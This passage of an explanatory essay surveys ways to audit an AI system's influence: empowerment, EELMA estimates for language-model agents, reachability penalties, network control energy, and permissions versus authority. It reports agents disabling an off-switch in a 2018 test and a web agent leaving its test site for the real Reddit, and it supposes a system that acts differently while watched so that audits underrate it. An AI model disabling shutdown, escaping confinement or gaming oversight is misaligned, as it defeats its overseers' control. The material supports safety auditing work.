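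The number of outcomes also depends on the resolution at which they are recorded. Suppose the box on the dam can leave any depth of water from 0 to 4 metres in the village by opening and shutting the gate over an hour. An auditor who records the depth to the nearest metre will find 5 outcomes, or 2.3 bits, while one who records it to the nearest centimetre will find 401, or 8.6 bits. With perfect resolution, the number of outcomes would be limited only by the number of action sequences. Jung and colleagues point out that in a continuous simulation without noise, empowerment will usually take its maximum value everywhere, because every action ends in a slightly different state. They add a little random noise to represent the limited precision of real sensors and motors. Takahashi and Hayashi ask researchers to state the resolution they used and to keep it fixed when comparing systems.

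The horizon matters because empowerment reflects only what the agent can affect within n steps. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv note that on a uniform grid, empowerment grows only with the logarithm of n. If the grid contains an object the agent can move, empowerment jumps once the horizon is long enough for the agent to reach it. So low empowerment over a short horizon is weak evidence that it will be low over a longer one.

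Empowerment can fall as the horizon grows. From state 1 in the three-state example, the best effective number of choices rises from 1.71 over one step to 2.17 over two, then drops to 2.02 over five. The standard definition uses only the state after the last step, so it leaves out effects that have worn off by then. For example, the village might be dry again a month after the flood. An auditor can avoid this by recording the whole course of events instead of the final state, which the 2005 definition allows.

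Empowerment also depends on the starting state. Jung and colleagues calculated three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 squares. It ranged from 1.55 to 2.75 nats, equivalent to about 5 to 16 distinct outcomes. It was generally low in the corners and rose near a waiting passenger, because the taxi could then pick the passenger up. A confinement that looks tight from a system's starting state may therefore be much looser from another state the system can reach.

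### What an agent could do, and what it believes it can do

An agent's influence also depends on what it knows. In the Council of Ministers example from the previous section, under the rule requiring four countries' approval, Luxembourg's vote was decisive in 1 of the 32 combinations of the other members' votes. If Luxembourg knew how the others would vote, it would have 1 bit of empowerment in that combination and none in the rest, an average of 1/32 of a bit. (This average, in bits, always equals the Penrose–Banzhaf index.) If Luxembourg had to vote without knowing, its empowerment would be only about a thousandth of a bit, because its vote would barely change a proposal's odds of passing.

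Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, separate several quantities that all go by the name of empowerment:

- *Objective empowerment* uses the environment's real transition probabilities. It measures the control an agent could have in principle.
- *Subjective empowerment* uses the agent's beliefs about those probabilities. It measures the control the agent believes it has.
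- *True empowerment* is what the agent can actually do, given its mistaken beliefs and its own goals. Wilson and colleagues have no way to calculate it.

They also distinguish potential from actual empowerment. A footballer with the ball could send it in many directions. In front of an open goal, a player who wants to score will send it in only one, so the player's actual empowerment is smaller.

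The main example is a simulated maze in the shape of a T, with cheese at the end of one arm and an electric shock at the end of the other. The agent can go left, go right, or go down to a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it enters either arm, it stays there, so its empowerment is zero. At the start, it has three actions but an empowerment of only 1 bit. It doesn't know where the cheese is, so going left and going right have the same probabilities of cheese and shock, and count as one option. After it visits the cue, all three actions have different predictable results, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

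Reading the cue did not change the maze, so an auditor who calculated the agent's empowerment from what it knew at the start would have underestimated what it could do one step later. The cautious approach is to use objective, potential empowerment and assume that the agent knows the state of the world. If a system is connected to a floodgate without knowing it, subjective empowerment could be far too low an estimate of what the system can do.

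Actual empowerment can be even more misleading. Wilson and colleagues observe that a cheese-loving agent in the maze has an actual empowerment of zero, because it always goes to the cue and then to the cheese. A system that always opens the floodgate would also score zero.

The maze also shows how easily the choice of variables can spoil the measure. A standard software version of the maze records the agent's position, its reward and the cue separately, which gives 24 possible observations. Each action then leads to different observations, so empowerment is already at its maximum on the first step and the cue seems to make no difference. Wilson and colleagues suggest measuring empowerment only over observations that the agent has preferences about. The equivalent for an audit would be to measure it over what people outside the box have preferences about.

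They argue that physical constraints are the right control for agents with no empowerment, and that agents with high empowerment need controls that work through their preferences. The example does not support this broader conclusion, because the maze walls confine the agent just as much after it has read the cue as before.

### Estimating the influence of language-model agents

The examples so far are small enough to calculate exactly. But a language model that browses the web reads and writes free text, so the same situation can appear in many different wordings, and nobody has a table of transition probabilities. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) presents EELMA, a method for this case. It is meant to measure an agent's general ability without anyone having to write tasks and score the answers.

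EELMA estimates *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between an agent's next action and the state at a random later moment, averaged over the states the agent visits. Near moments are more likely to be picked than distant ones. The agent chooses its actions in its usual way, and EELMA does not search for the action distribution that would maximize the mutual information.

The method takes triples from records of the agent at work, each made up of a current observation, the action that followed and a later observation. A pretrained language model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same situation get similar lists. A neural network then learns to pick the real later observation out of a batch that also contains later observations from other records. It learns to do this both from the current observation alone and from the observation and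 the action together. If knowing the action makes the real later observation easier to recognise, the action must carry information about the future.

In each case, the network produces a score that approximates how much more likely the later observation is, given what the network knows, than it would be otherwise. Subtracting one score from the other leaves

log [P(later observation | observation, action) / P(later observation | observation)]

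and the average of this over the data is the estimate. It is only approximate. Each score contains an error that shrinks as the batch grows, and the two errors need not cancel. The training procedure does give a lower bound on each of the two quantities, but the difference between two lower bounds can be either too high or too low.

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA in two games where they could calculate effective empowerment directly by counting transitions. In the first, an agent moved around a grid of 25 squares. Its empowerment was lowest when immovable boxes shut it in, higher when it had a way out between the boxes, and highest when the boxes shut it in but it could push them. The second game was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three rods and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With four disks, it has 81 arrangements. EELMA's estimates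 for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the direct calculation, where 1 would mean the same order.

They then had a language model reword the descriptions of each state. Direct counting treats every new wording as a new state, and its typical error rose to 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. EELMA's errors were 0.05 and 0.13 bits. Its advantage in the Tower of Hanoi is less certain than it appears from these figures, because in another comparison in the same paper, its average estimate for the reworded game was 0.025 bits when the correct value was 0.295.

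The more realistic tests used WebArena, a set of working copies of websites on which agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. Song and colleagues compared four models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B) on four sites. Estimated empowerment had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 with the agents' task scores on three of the sites: a software repository, a copy of the forum Reddit and the administration pages of a shop. It had no relationship with their scores on the fourth, the shop itself. Song and colleagues suggest that the agents could already navigate the shop well enough, and that their scores were limited by their reasoning about prices.

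The high correlations are modest evidence because there were only four models on each site. When Song and colleagues pooled all 16 pairs of model and site, the correlation fell to 0.39. Five simpler measures, such as the variety of pages an agent visited, did worse, with the best reaching 0.16.

On the copy of Reddit, Qwen did poorly at the tasks but had a fairly high empowerment score. In about 40% of its runs, it left the test site for outside websites, mostly the real Reddit, and the variety of pages there raised its score. The high score was misleading about the agent's skill, but it correctly indicated that the agent was poorly confined, since it could reach more of the world than the test environment.

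The other failure came from τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer service requests with software tools. On airline requests, larger models had higher empowerment, as expected. On retail requests, where all three models failed more than 90% of the time, the order was reversed. The smaller models called tools that did not exist, and the system replied with many different error messages. Since each message depended on what the agent had done, EELMA counted them as influence. A more careful choice of state variables would have left the error messages out.

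### Logging in

Song and colleagues also tested whether empowerment could reveal when an agent gains more access. They changed the shop's administration site so that agents started logged out. To do its task, an agent first had to find the page with the username and password and then type them in.

GPT-4o logged in in 137 of 182 runs when it had a memory of its previous step, and in none of the 20 runs without that memory. GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182 of its runs. The average estimated empowerment was 0.268 bits when GPT-4o typed valid login details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. Most of the clear evidence for this difference comes from the passwords. The estimates for valid and invalid usernames did not differ significantly, perhaps because a username gives no access until the right password follows it.

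True mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure must be too low by at least 0.094 bits. That minimum error is about a third of the score for valid entries, so the difference between the two averages is more trustworthy than either average alone.

The result is useful because an action count would have missed the change. The agent had the same actions (click, type and scroll) before and after it logged in. Song and colleagues propose using sudden rises in empowerment to flag such moments for human review, so that no one has to list them in advance. They acknowledge that the measure does not capture an agent's indirect influence on the beliefs and decisions of others, so it might not flag an agent that persuaded an employee to log in on its behalf.

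### Why a safety limit needs the maximum

EELMA measures an agent's influence under its own policy, so the estimate can change even when the agent's options stay the same. In the grid game, Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting. Estimated empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, although the agent had the same moves and the same boxes to push. The lower figure is not a reliable measure of confinement, because a user could restore the instruction and the agent's influence would rise again.

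They also compared effective empowerment with the theoretical maximum, which they calculated with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. With more boxes on the grid or more disks in the Tower of Hanoi, the agents fell further below the maximum. The gap consists of options that the agents had but did not use well, and that a more capable model might use in the same environment.

In the example of the box on the dam, suppose the system presses A, which opens the gate, once in a thousand presses during testing. The mutual information between its presses and the state of the gate is then about 0.01 bits, or zero if it never presses A. Its empowerment is 1 bit in both cases. A test that measured mutual information would therefore give the lowest score to a system that avoided pressing A only while people were watching.

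For large systems, however, the maximum is hard to find. Takahashi and Hayashi recommend using learned estimators and reporting the result as a lower bound. A lower bound may be good enough for comparing the abilities of two robots, but it can't show that a system's influence is small. The upper bound of T × log₂|A| is easy to calculate, but it allows one bit per press even for the dead box.

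## Reachable states, and the cost of reaching them

If an auditor can list the outcomes of a system's actions, the list is more informative than the number of outcomes. The *reachable set* contains every state that some sequence of available actions can bring about within the horizon. An auditor can build it by starting with the current state, adding every state that a single action can lead to, and repeating this from each new state until the horizon runs out or no new states appear. The set for the box on the dam contains a dry village and a flooded one, while the lamp box's set is the same size but contains no flood.

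In a deterministic world, empowerment depends only on how many states the agent can reach, not on which ones. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that an agent could lose access to one state and gain access to another without its empowerment changing. A rule that penalizes an agent only when its empowerment falls could therefore let it smash a vase without penalty.

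The reachable set also includes states reached by accident. Suppose button A has a 1% chance of opening the floodgate and button B never opens it. The system has very little control over the gate, and its empowerment over one press is only about 0.005 bits. But the flood is in the reachable set. An auditor wants a guarantee that no sequence of actions leads to a flood, which is a claim about this set.

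### A graded version of reachability

Membership of the set is a yes-or-no matter, so a state one step away counts the same as a state a thousand steps away. Krakovna and colleagues use a graded version. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and E is the average over chance events. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant states count for less. With γ = 0.9, a state that the agent can reach for certain in three steps has a reachability of 0.9³, or about 0.73. A state it can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γ = 1, distance stops mattering, and R is the agent's best chance of ever getting there.

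One can calculate R step by step:

R(y; y) = 1

R(x; y) = γ × max over a of Σ p(z | x, a) R(z; y), for x ≠ y

The sum runs over every state z that action a might lead to. The agent takes whichever action gives the best average reachability from the next state, and each step multiplies the result by γ. For example, suppose a lamp's switch sticks half the time. With γ = 0.9, the reachability of "lit" from "dark" is R = 0.9 × (½ × 1 + ½ × R), which gives R ≈ 0.82. Without discounting it is 1, because the switch will work eventually.

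### One vase and a hundred

Krakovna and colleagues wanted to train agents that avoid side effects. If a robot earns its reward for carrying a box across a room quickly, it has no reason to walk around a vase. Listing everything it should leave alone would be endless, so they subtract a general penalty from the reward:

reward − β × d(s; s′)

Here d measures how far the current state s deviates from a *baseline* state s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A ban on irreversible actions would prevent a robot from making an omelette, because it would have to break eggs. With a penalty, the robot can break the eggs if the reward for the omelette is large enough.

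The simplest choice of d is 1 − R(s; s′), which measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline. If the robot breaks a vase, it can never get back, so R is 0 and the penalty is 1. The penalty is the same if it breaks a hundred vases. So if a task requires one irreversible action, the penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid others.

*Relative reachability* considers all the states the agent might want to reach, instead of only the baseline:

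d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every state x in the model, and |S| is the number of states. For each x, the formula measures how much harder x is to reach from the current state than from the baseline. It counts states that have become easier to reach as zero, then averages over all states.

This gives a hundred broken vases a higher penalty than one, but the difference may be smaller than a reader would expect. Suppose the model records only which of 100 vases are intact, and the agent can break any of them but mend none. Without discounting, breaking one vase puts half of all the states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. The penalty for breaking k vases is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, which is 0.992 for seven vases and almost exactly 1 for all hundred. After breaking seven, the agent therefore has very little reason to spare the other 93.

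### What to compare the agent's effects with

An obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer. The agent only has to walk to a goal square, and can get there just as fast without touching the dish. But the customer eating the sushi is an irreversible change, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to take the dish off the belt, which they call *interference*.

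The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. This baseline causes a problem when the agent's job is to prevent something. In a second task, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so saving it counts as a deviation from the baseline. After collecting the reward, the agent can lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

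The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent is penalized only once for each action, so it gains nothing by undoing the action later. However, comparing only the current state with this baseline would miss delayed effects. When the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the breakage. The method therefore simulates what would follow from the action and from inaction, with the agent idle afterward in both cases, and compares the two over all later steps.

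A third task tested the measures' sensitivity to the size of the effect. A box blocks the agent's way. The agent can take the shortest route by pushing the box permanently into a corner, or a slightly longer route by pushing it aside. Even pushing it aside is strictly irreversible, because the agent can push the box back but then ends up on the other side of it. The table gives the results for the discounted versions of both measures.

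| Measure | Baseline | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the vase safe | Keeps the box out of the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − R(s; s′) | Starting state | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 − R(s; s′) | Inaction | Yes | No | No |
| 1 − R(s; s′) | Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

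The "yes" for the sushi in the first row is an accident. The agent cannot get back to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always 1 and does not affect its choices. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline also passed all three tests when Krakovna and colleagues removed the discounting, because lifting the vase off the belt is reversible and so incurs no penalty without discounting.

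Doing nothing can be a bad standard for judging an agent's actions. If an agent driving along a winding road stops steering, the car will crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car would count as harmless.

### What followed the 2018 experiments

These experiments used small grids and an agent that learned a separate value for every action in every state. Two years later, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), by much the same team, described a case in which the stepwise baseline fails. An agent has to open its front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the vase will break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

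The 2020 paper therefore recommends running the baseline from the beginning of the task, as the inaction baseline does. The agent then closes the door, but the same baseline led agents to put the vase back on the belt in 2018, and the new experiments did not include that task. Closing the door and putting back the vase both undo an earlier action, and the agent cannot tell from the baseline alone which reversal people would want.

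One reason to care about reachability, according to the same paper, is that people may want the agent to do other tasks later. The paper's method rewards the agent for remaining able to reach randomly chosen goals that it could also have reached by default. In deterministic worlds, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability. In a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, an agent rewarded only for being able to return to the start caused two side effects per round, while an agent using the new method caused none. With three boxes and three coins, the exact method ran out of memory. An agent using an approximation caused about one side effect per round, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

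Memory is a problem because the exact calculation compares every state with every other. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) note in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that the work grows with the square of the number of states, so a thousand states make a million pairs. They used a related measure, *attainable utility*, which replaces reachable states with achievable rewards. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on that measure and adjusts the penalty's weight while the agent is running. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses stepwise inaction, an older baseline.

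For software agents built on language models, nobody can list the states, so researchers have gone back to asking whether each action can be undone. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a person first writes down which tools reverse the effects of which others. Before the agent changes anything, the program looks for a sequence of tool calls that would undo the change. It scores each step of the sequence from 0 to 1 and blocks the action if the lowest score is below 0.8.

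Kang and colleagues tested this with six models on three kinds of customer service request. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations, with the largest gains for weaker models handling airline requests. On retail requests, scores fell for five of the six models. These scores measure completed tasks, so they do not show how much harm the blocking prevented. Taking the lowest score brings back the problem of the hundred vases, since a plan with one irreversible step and a plan with ten both score zero.

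### Whose options the flood removes

All these measures count the options of a particular actor. The formula for R takes the maximum over the agent's own policies. That was reasonable in the grids, where the agent could walk almost anywhere and moved the boxes itself, but it works badly for a tightly confined system, as the dam example shows.

Suppose the village has ten houses, each either white or yellow. The dry village then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, and one flooded state, in which the houses are gone for good, brings the total to 1,025. The system can open the floodgate but cannot paint, so while the village is dry, it can reach only the current state and the flooded one. If it floods the village, it can no longer reach the dry state. Its relative reachability penalty, without discounting and compared with inaction, is therefore 1/1025, or about 0.001.

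The residents can repaint their houses however they like, so together they can reach all 1,024 dry states. The flood makes all of these states unreachable. If R uses the residents' policies instead, pressing the same button has a cost of 1024/1025, or about 0.999. Switching the lamp on or off has no cost for anyone, because whoever controls the switch can reverse it and it doesn't change anyone else's options.

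The gap between the two figures grows as the village has more to lose. With twenty houses there are more than a million dry states, and the system's own penalty for the flood falls to about one in a million. If the model leaves out the paint and has only the states "dry" and "flooded", both penalties are 1/2. Describing the residents' lives in more detail therefore lowers the system's penalty for the flood.

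An auditor who measures the flood's effect on "the residents" must also specify whether they can act together. The figure of 0.999 assumes they can. A household that can paint only its own house can reach just two dry states, so for that household the flood's penalty is 2/1025. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people care more about being able to reach. An auditor could use such weights to give the flood a large penalty under any of these counts, but would first have to know that the flood matters.

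The choice also affects whether people keep control of the system. In another of the 2018 tests, an agent could disable a switch that would otherwise turn it off before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when their relative reachability penalty counted only losses, but not when it also counted gains. This is probably because disabling the switch preserves the agent's options, which a penalty for lost options does not discourage.

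Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 office-software tools for AI agents into five classes by how reversible their effects are. They judge reversibility relative to a named "principal", the person or program that would have to do the reversing. Exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state, a principal who can restore it alone, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Their draft ratings put 31 tools in the class for exact restoration and 115 in the most severe class, which includes sending content to outsiders.

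Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with the help of an AI system. Only 75 matched the draft, and 67 were higher. Some differences came from assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and who might have seen the change.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested recovery when someone else had worked on a file after the agent changed it. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text exactly but erased the other person's work. In a database, deleting a table the agent had created made everything look as it had before, but also deleted a row someone had added in the meantime. Both recoveries would have counted as perfect in a test that compared only the first and last states. Anyone defining a measure of reachability has to specify whose options count, and for confinement they should include those of the people outside the box.

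### Steering a network from a few inputs

Reachability can also mislead about the agent's own power, because it ignores how much force the agent must apply. A discount factor accounts for the number of steps but not their size. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems, has studied this problem for networks with few inputs.

A system is *controllable* if a suitable choice of inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, compare this with a driver who uses the pedals and steering wheel to make a car go at any speed in any direction. They asked how many parts of a large network one has to drive directly to control all of it. The standard model gives each node of the network a number, such as the traffic through a router, and updates the numbers at each step:

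x(t + 1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

The list x(t) holds the state of every node, the table A records how strongly each node affects the others, u(t) is the controller's input, and B records which nodes receive it. An input pushes the state in one direction immediately, in a second direction after the network has passed it on once, and so on. The system is controllable if these directions together span the whole space of states. This test allows inputs of any size.

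In a chain, where each node affects only the next, driving the first node is enough. A node that sends signals to three others needs more help. All three receive the same signal, so the controller cannot set them independently, and has to drive two of them directly as well as the first. Liu and colleagues proved that a similar rule works for any directed network. One picks the largest possible set of links in which no two links share a starting node or an end node. The controller must then drive every node that no link in the set points to. (If there are none, it still has to drive one.)

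Liu and colleagues applied the rule to 37 real networks. Controlling the networks through which genes regulate each other would require driving about 80% of the nodes. Some social networks needed very few, such as one person out of 77 in a manufacturing company and 2 out of 46 in a consulting firm. They concluded that a few individuals could "in principle" control such a system.

If this result applied directly to confinement, an AI system that could message one employee could put the whole company into any state it chose.

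### The energy needed when inputs are few

Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, raise several objections to this approach. The number of nodes one has to drive depends heavily on whether the model lets each node's current value affect its own next value. If it does, and there is a path from every node to every other, almost any such network is controllable from any single node. A yes-or-no test of controllability also does not show how difficult the control would be.

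They measure the difficulty by the *control energy*, the sum of the squares of all the inputs. The main tool is the *controllability Gramian*, a table calculated from A and B:

W = Σ Aᵗ B Bᵀ (Aᵀ)ᵗ, summed over the steps from t = 0 to T − 1

The Gramian W describes how far a fixed amount of energy can move the system in each direction. The states the system can reach from zero with one unit of energy form an ellipsoid, a stretched or flattened ball. Moving the system a given distance takes less energy along the ellipsoid's long axes than along its short ones. The least energy needed to reach a target x is xᵀW⁻¹x. For the hardest target at distance 1, this equals 1/λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of W and the square of the ellipsoid's shortest half-width.

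The energy needed can become very large in a chain of nodes. Suppose each node passes half its value to the next, and the controller drives only the first. To give the tenth node a value of 1, the controller needs an input of 2⁹ = 512, because the signal halves nine times on the way. The energy is 512², or about 260,000. For a chain of n nodes it is 4ⁿ⁻¹, which is about 270 billion for twenty nodes. The chain is controllable at any length, but a controller with limited energy can't reach most of its states.

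Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that this happens in a broad class of networks. If links have the same strength in both directions and disturbances die away, the energy needed to reach the hardest target grows at least exponentially with the size of the network, as long as the number of driven nodes stays the same. For a network of 1,000 nodes in which the slowest disturbance shrinks by 10% per step, their lower bound on the energy is more than 10⁹⁰ units with one driven node, about 200 million with ten, and about 1.3 with a hundred. In some networks, driving a fixed fraction of the nodes keeps the energy constant however large the network becomes.

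All three scientists behind the 2011 result later worked on *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks* (Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues, 2015). It found that when a controller drives D of a network's N nodes, the energy needed to reach the hardest target grows roughly as e^(N/D). In real networks driven from a single node, the energy needed varied by more than a hundred orders of magnitude depending on the direction in which the state moved. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of which variables to drive and the energy this takes as separate design questions.

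So the one employee who could in principle steer a company of 77 might need impossibly strong influence to do it. "Influence" is only a loose equivalent of energy, since people do not respond in proportion to the size of the messages they receive. The comparison is more exact for a system whose outputs have a fixed maximum. If the controller of the ten-node chain can only send numbers between −1 and 1, the last node can never exceed 1/512, whatever policy the controller follows. The test for controllability does not reveal this limit.

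Despite this result, a few inputs can steer some networks with little energy. Suppose the nodes form a ring and each passes its full value to the next. The controller can feed in the target values one at a time and let them travel round to their places, so one driven node can reach any target at distance 1 with one unit of energy. If each link in a chain doubles the signal instead of halving it, giving the tenth node a value of 1 takes an input of 1/512. Chaotic systems also amplify small inputs, so steering them in some ways takes little energy.

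A safety audit needs to know how much energy it takes to reach the easiest harmful target. The energy needed to reach the hardest target is also the wrong figure, because it shows only that there is something the system can't easily do, and the harmful states may lie in an easy direction. Yan and colleagues found that even with few driven nodes, some directions take little energy. *Prevalence and scalable control of localized networks* (2022) finds that in networks where strong interactions are mostly local, a driven node can efficiently control the nodes it interacts with strongly, while the energy needed to control distant ones becomes prohibitive. For example, a system wired to a floodgate may be unable to influence the next valley but still be able to flood the village right below the dam.

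*Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control* (2013) shows that a nearby target can require a long detour. For example, a car moving forward can't end up one metre further back at the same forward speed without stopping, reversing and accelerating again. As with empowerment, an auditor therefore has to check the whole course of events as well as the final state.

A difficult calculation is a weaker barrier than a limit on energy. *Global network control from local information* (2025) notes that standard methods can fail in large networks that are provably controllable, because they require inverting the Gramian, which may be infeasible. It also presents a method that avoids the inversion and finds each node's input from information about its neighbourhood. That method would have weakened any confinement that relied on the calculation being too hard, even though the network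 and the available inputs were unchanged.

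## Permissions and what they let a software agent cause

A software agent acts on the world mostly through other programs, and engineers already keep lists of what each program may do. A program's *permissions* are the operations it may perform directly, such as writing to a certain file. Its *authority* is everything it can cause, including through other programs and people. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) made this distinction central to the study of access control, the part of computer security that deals with who may do what.

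Suppose a program has no permission to change a computer's password file, but it may send messages to a second program that has this permission. If the second program writes whatever the first one sends to the file, the first has authority over the file without having permission to change it. Miller's thesis *Robust Composition* (2006) uses this case to show that authority depends on both how permissions are arranged across the whole system and how the other programs behave.

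### A file, a scheduler and a mail server

Suppose a sports club gives an AI agent one permission, to write to a file called reminders.txt. Every morning, a scheduling program reads the file and passes each line to a mail server, which sends it to the address at the start of the line. The server delivers mail only to the club's 400 members. The table lists the links through which one part of this system can affect another.

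| From | To | Reason for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | reminders.txt | The agent may write to the file |
| reminders.txt | Scheduler | The scheduler reads the file and acts on it |
| Scheduler | Mail server | The scheduler may submit messages |
| Mail server | 400 inboxes | The server delivers messages to members |

To compute the agent's authority, an engineer starts with the agent, adds everything it links to, then everything those objects link to, and so on until nothing new appears. The first round adds the file, the second the scheduler, the third the mail server and the fourth the 400 inboxes, for a total of 403 objects.

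Suppose a second agent has ten permissions, each letting it write to a different file in a folder that no other program reads. Its authority covers only those ten files, whereas the first agent can affect 403 objects with one permission.

Only the first link in the table appears on the agent's own list of permissions. The second exists because the *scheduler* has permission to read the file, and influence runs the opposite way, from the file to the scheduler. An engineer who checked only the agent's permissions would miss the second link.

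This search resembles the one that builds a reachable set, but it takes far less computation because it runs over objects instead of states. A file of 1,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states but is a single point in the graph. The graph shows which objects the agent can affect, but not how much it can change them. It would look the same if the agent could alter only one letter of each message. It also leaves out effects beyond the inboxes. For example, a member who reads that a match is off may stay at home.

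### The same task with less authority

Miller and Shapiro compare two ways of copying a file on Unix operating systems. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the program `cp` two file names. `cp` needs access to all the user's files to open the right ones, because the user might have typed any name. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` produces the same copy, but the system opens the two files first and hands them to `cat`, which could do its job with access to nothing else.

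Ordinary operating systems run both programs with all the user's authority. Miller and Shapiro point out that even a game of solitaire could search its user's email for something to sell without breaking any of the system's rules. They recommend giving each program only the authority its task requires, which they call the principle of least authority. For the club, this might mean replacing the agent's file with a form that accepts a date and a team, and having the scheduler compose the message.

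### Taking the programs' behaviour into account

The figure of 403 objects assumes that the scheduler passes on anything it finds in the file. Suppose its code instead sends one fixed sentence, "The reminders have changed", to the club secretary. Every permission stays the same, and the scheduler could still send mail to all the members, but the agent can now affect only four objects: the file, the scheduler, the mail server and the secretary's inbox. An engineer who relies on the smaller figure has to read the scheduler's code and make sure that nobody changes it later.

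Miller compares several such calculations. "Topology" in the table means the arrangement of permissions, without any knowledge of what the programs do.

| What the engineer calculates | Difficulty, in Miller's words | Covers indirect effects |
|---|---|---|
| Current permissions | Trivial | No |
| Eventual permissions | Intractable | No |
| Eventual authority | Intractable | Yes |
| Limit on authority from topology alone | Easy | Yes |
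| Limit on authority from topology and some behaviour | Interesting | Yes |

Eventual authority is the quantity a safety auditor wants, but it depends on everything the programs will ever do. The last two rows give sets certain to contain it. The agent can't affect an inbox outside such a set, but it may or may not be able to affect one inside. Miller prefers the last row because a limit based on topology alone rejects too many harmless arrangements. His definitions were informal. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal versions for a small programming language.

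A list of permissions can mislead even when everyone has followed good practice. In 1974, David Redell described a way to lend access and take it back. The lender gives the borrower access to a small forwarding program, which passes requests on to the real file until the lender switches it off. Miller and Shapiro report that later researchers nevertheless argued that systems of this type could not withdraw access. The borrower never had permission on the file itself, so there was no permission to withdraw. A security officer who asked for a list of everyone with permission on the file would therefore not find the borrower on it.

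Ignoring behaviour can also make a system look less restricted than it is. Miller and Shapiro describe a "data diode", a few lines of code that let one program write a number and another read it. From the topology alone, an engineer has to assume that the diode might pass on anything it receives, including access to other objects. The code shows that it passes only whole numbers, and only in one direction.

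Miller describes permission as relative to a frame of reference, and authority (what an agent can cause) as invariant. Suppose an agent emails reminders to a club's members. The settings menu might list "send a reminder" as a single permission, while the operating system would record it as a write to a file, a read and a call to the mail server. The number of permissions depends on the level at which they are counted, but the members receive the same mail.

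Both works leave out covert channels, which are ways of passing information that the system's rules don't cover, such as the timing of an action. A graph of permissions would therefore not have shown the radio signals in Bird and Layzell's circuits.

### Why no general method can trace a right

The club's permissions stay fixed, but in most systems programs can pass permissions to one another and create new programs. An auditor then has to ask whether a given party could ever obtain a given permission. In 1976, Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system.

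"Protection in Operating Systems" (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a system as a table with a row for each subject (a program or user) and a column for each object (a file or another subject). Each cell lists the rights the subject has over the object. The table changes through commands of the form "if these cells contain these rights, make these changes". A change can add or remove a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. For example, one command might let the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell that did not have it.

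The proof shows that such a table can work as a computer. It uses the Turing machine, a simple model of computation. The machine has a tape divided into squares, each containing a symbol, and a head that is on one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of internal states, and its rules specify what to write, where to move and which state to enter next. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can predict, for every machine, whether it will ever stop. One can translate any machine into a system of rights as follows:

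1. Create a subject for each square of the tape in use.
2. Record the symbol on each square as a right that the square's subject has over itself.
3. Record the order of the squares by giving each subject the right "own" over the next one.
4. Record where the head is, and the machine's internal state, by giving the subject at that square an extra right over itself, named after the state.
5. Write a command for each of the machine's rules.

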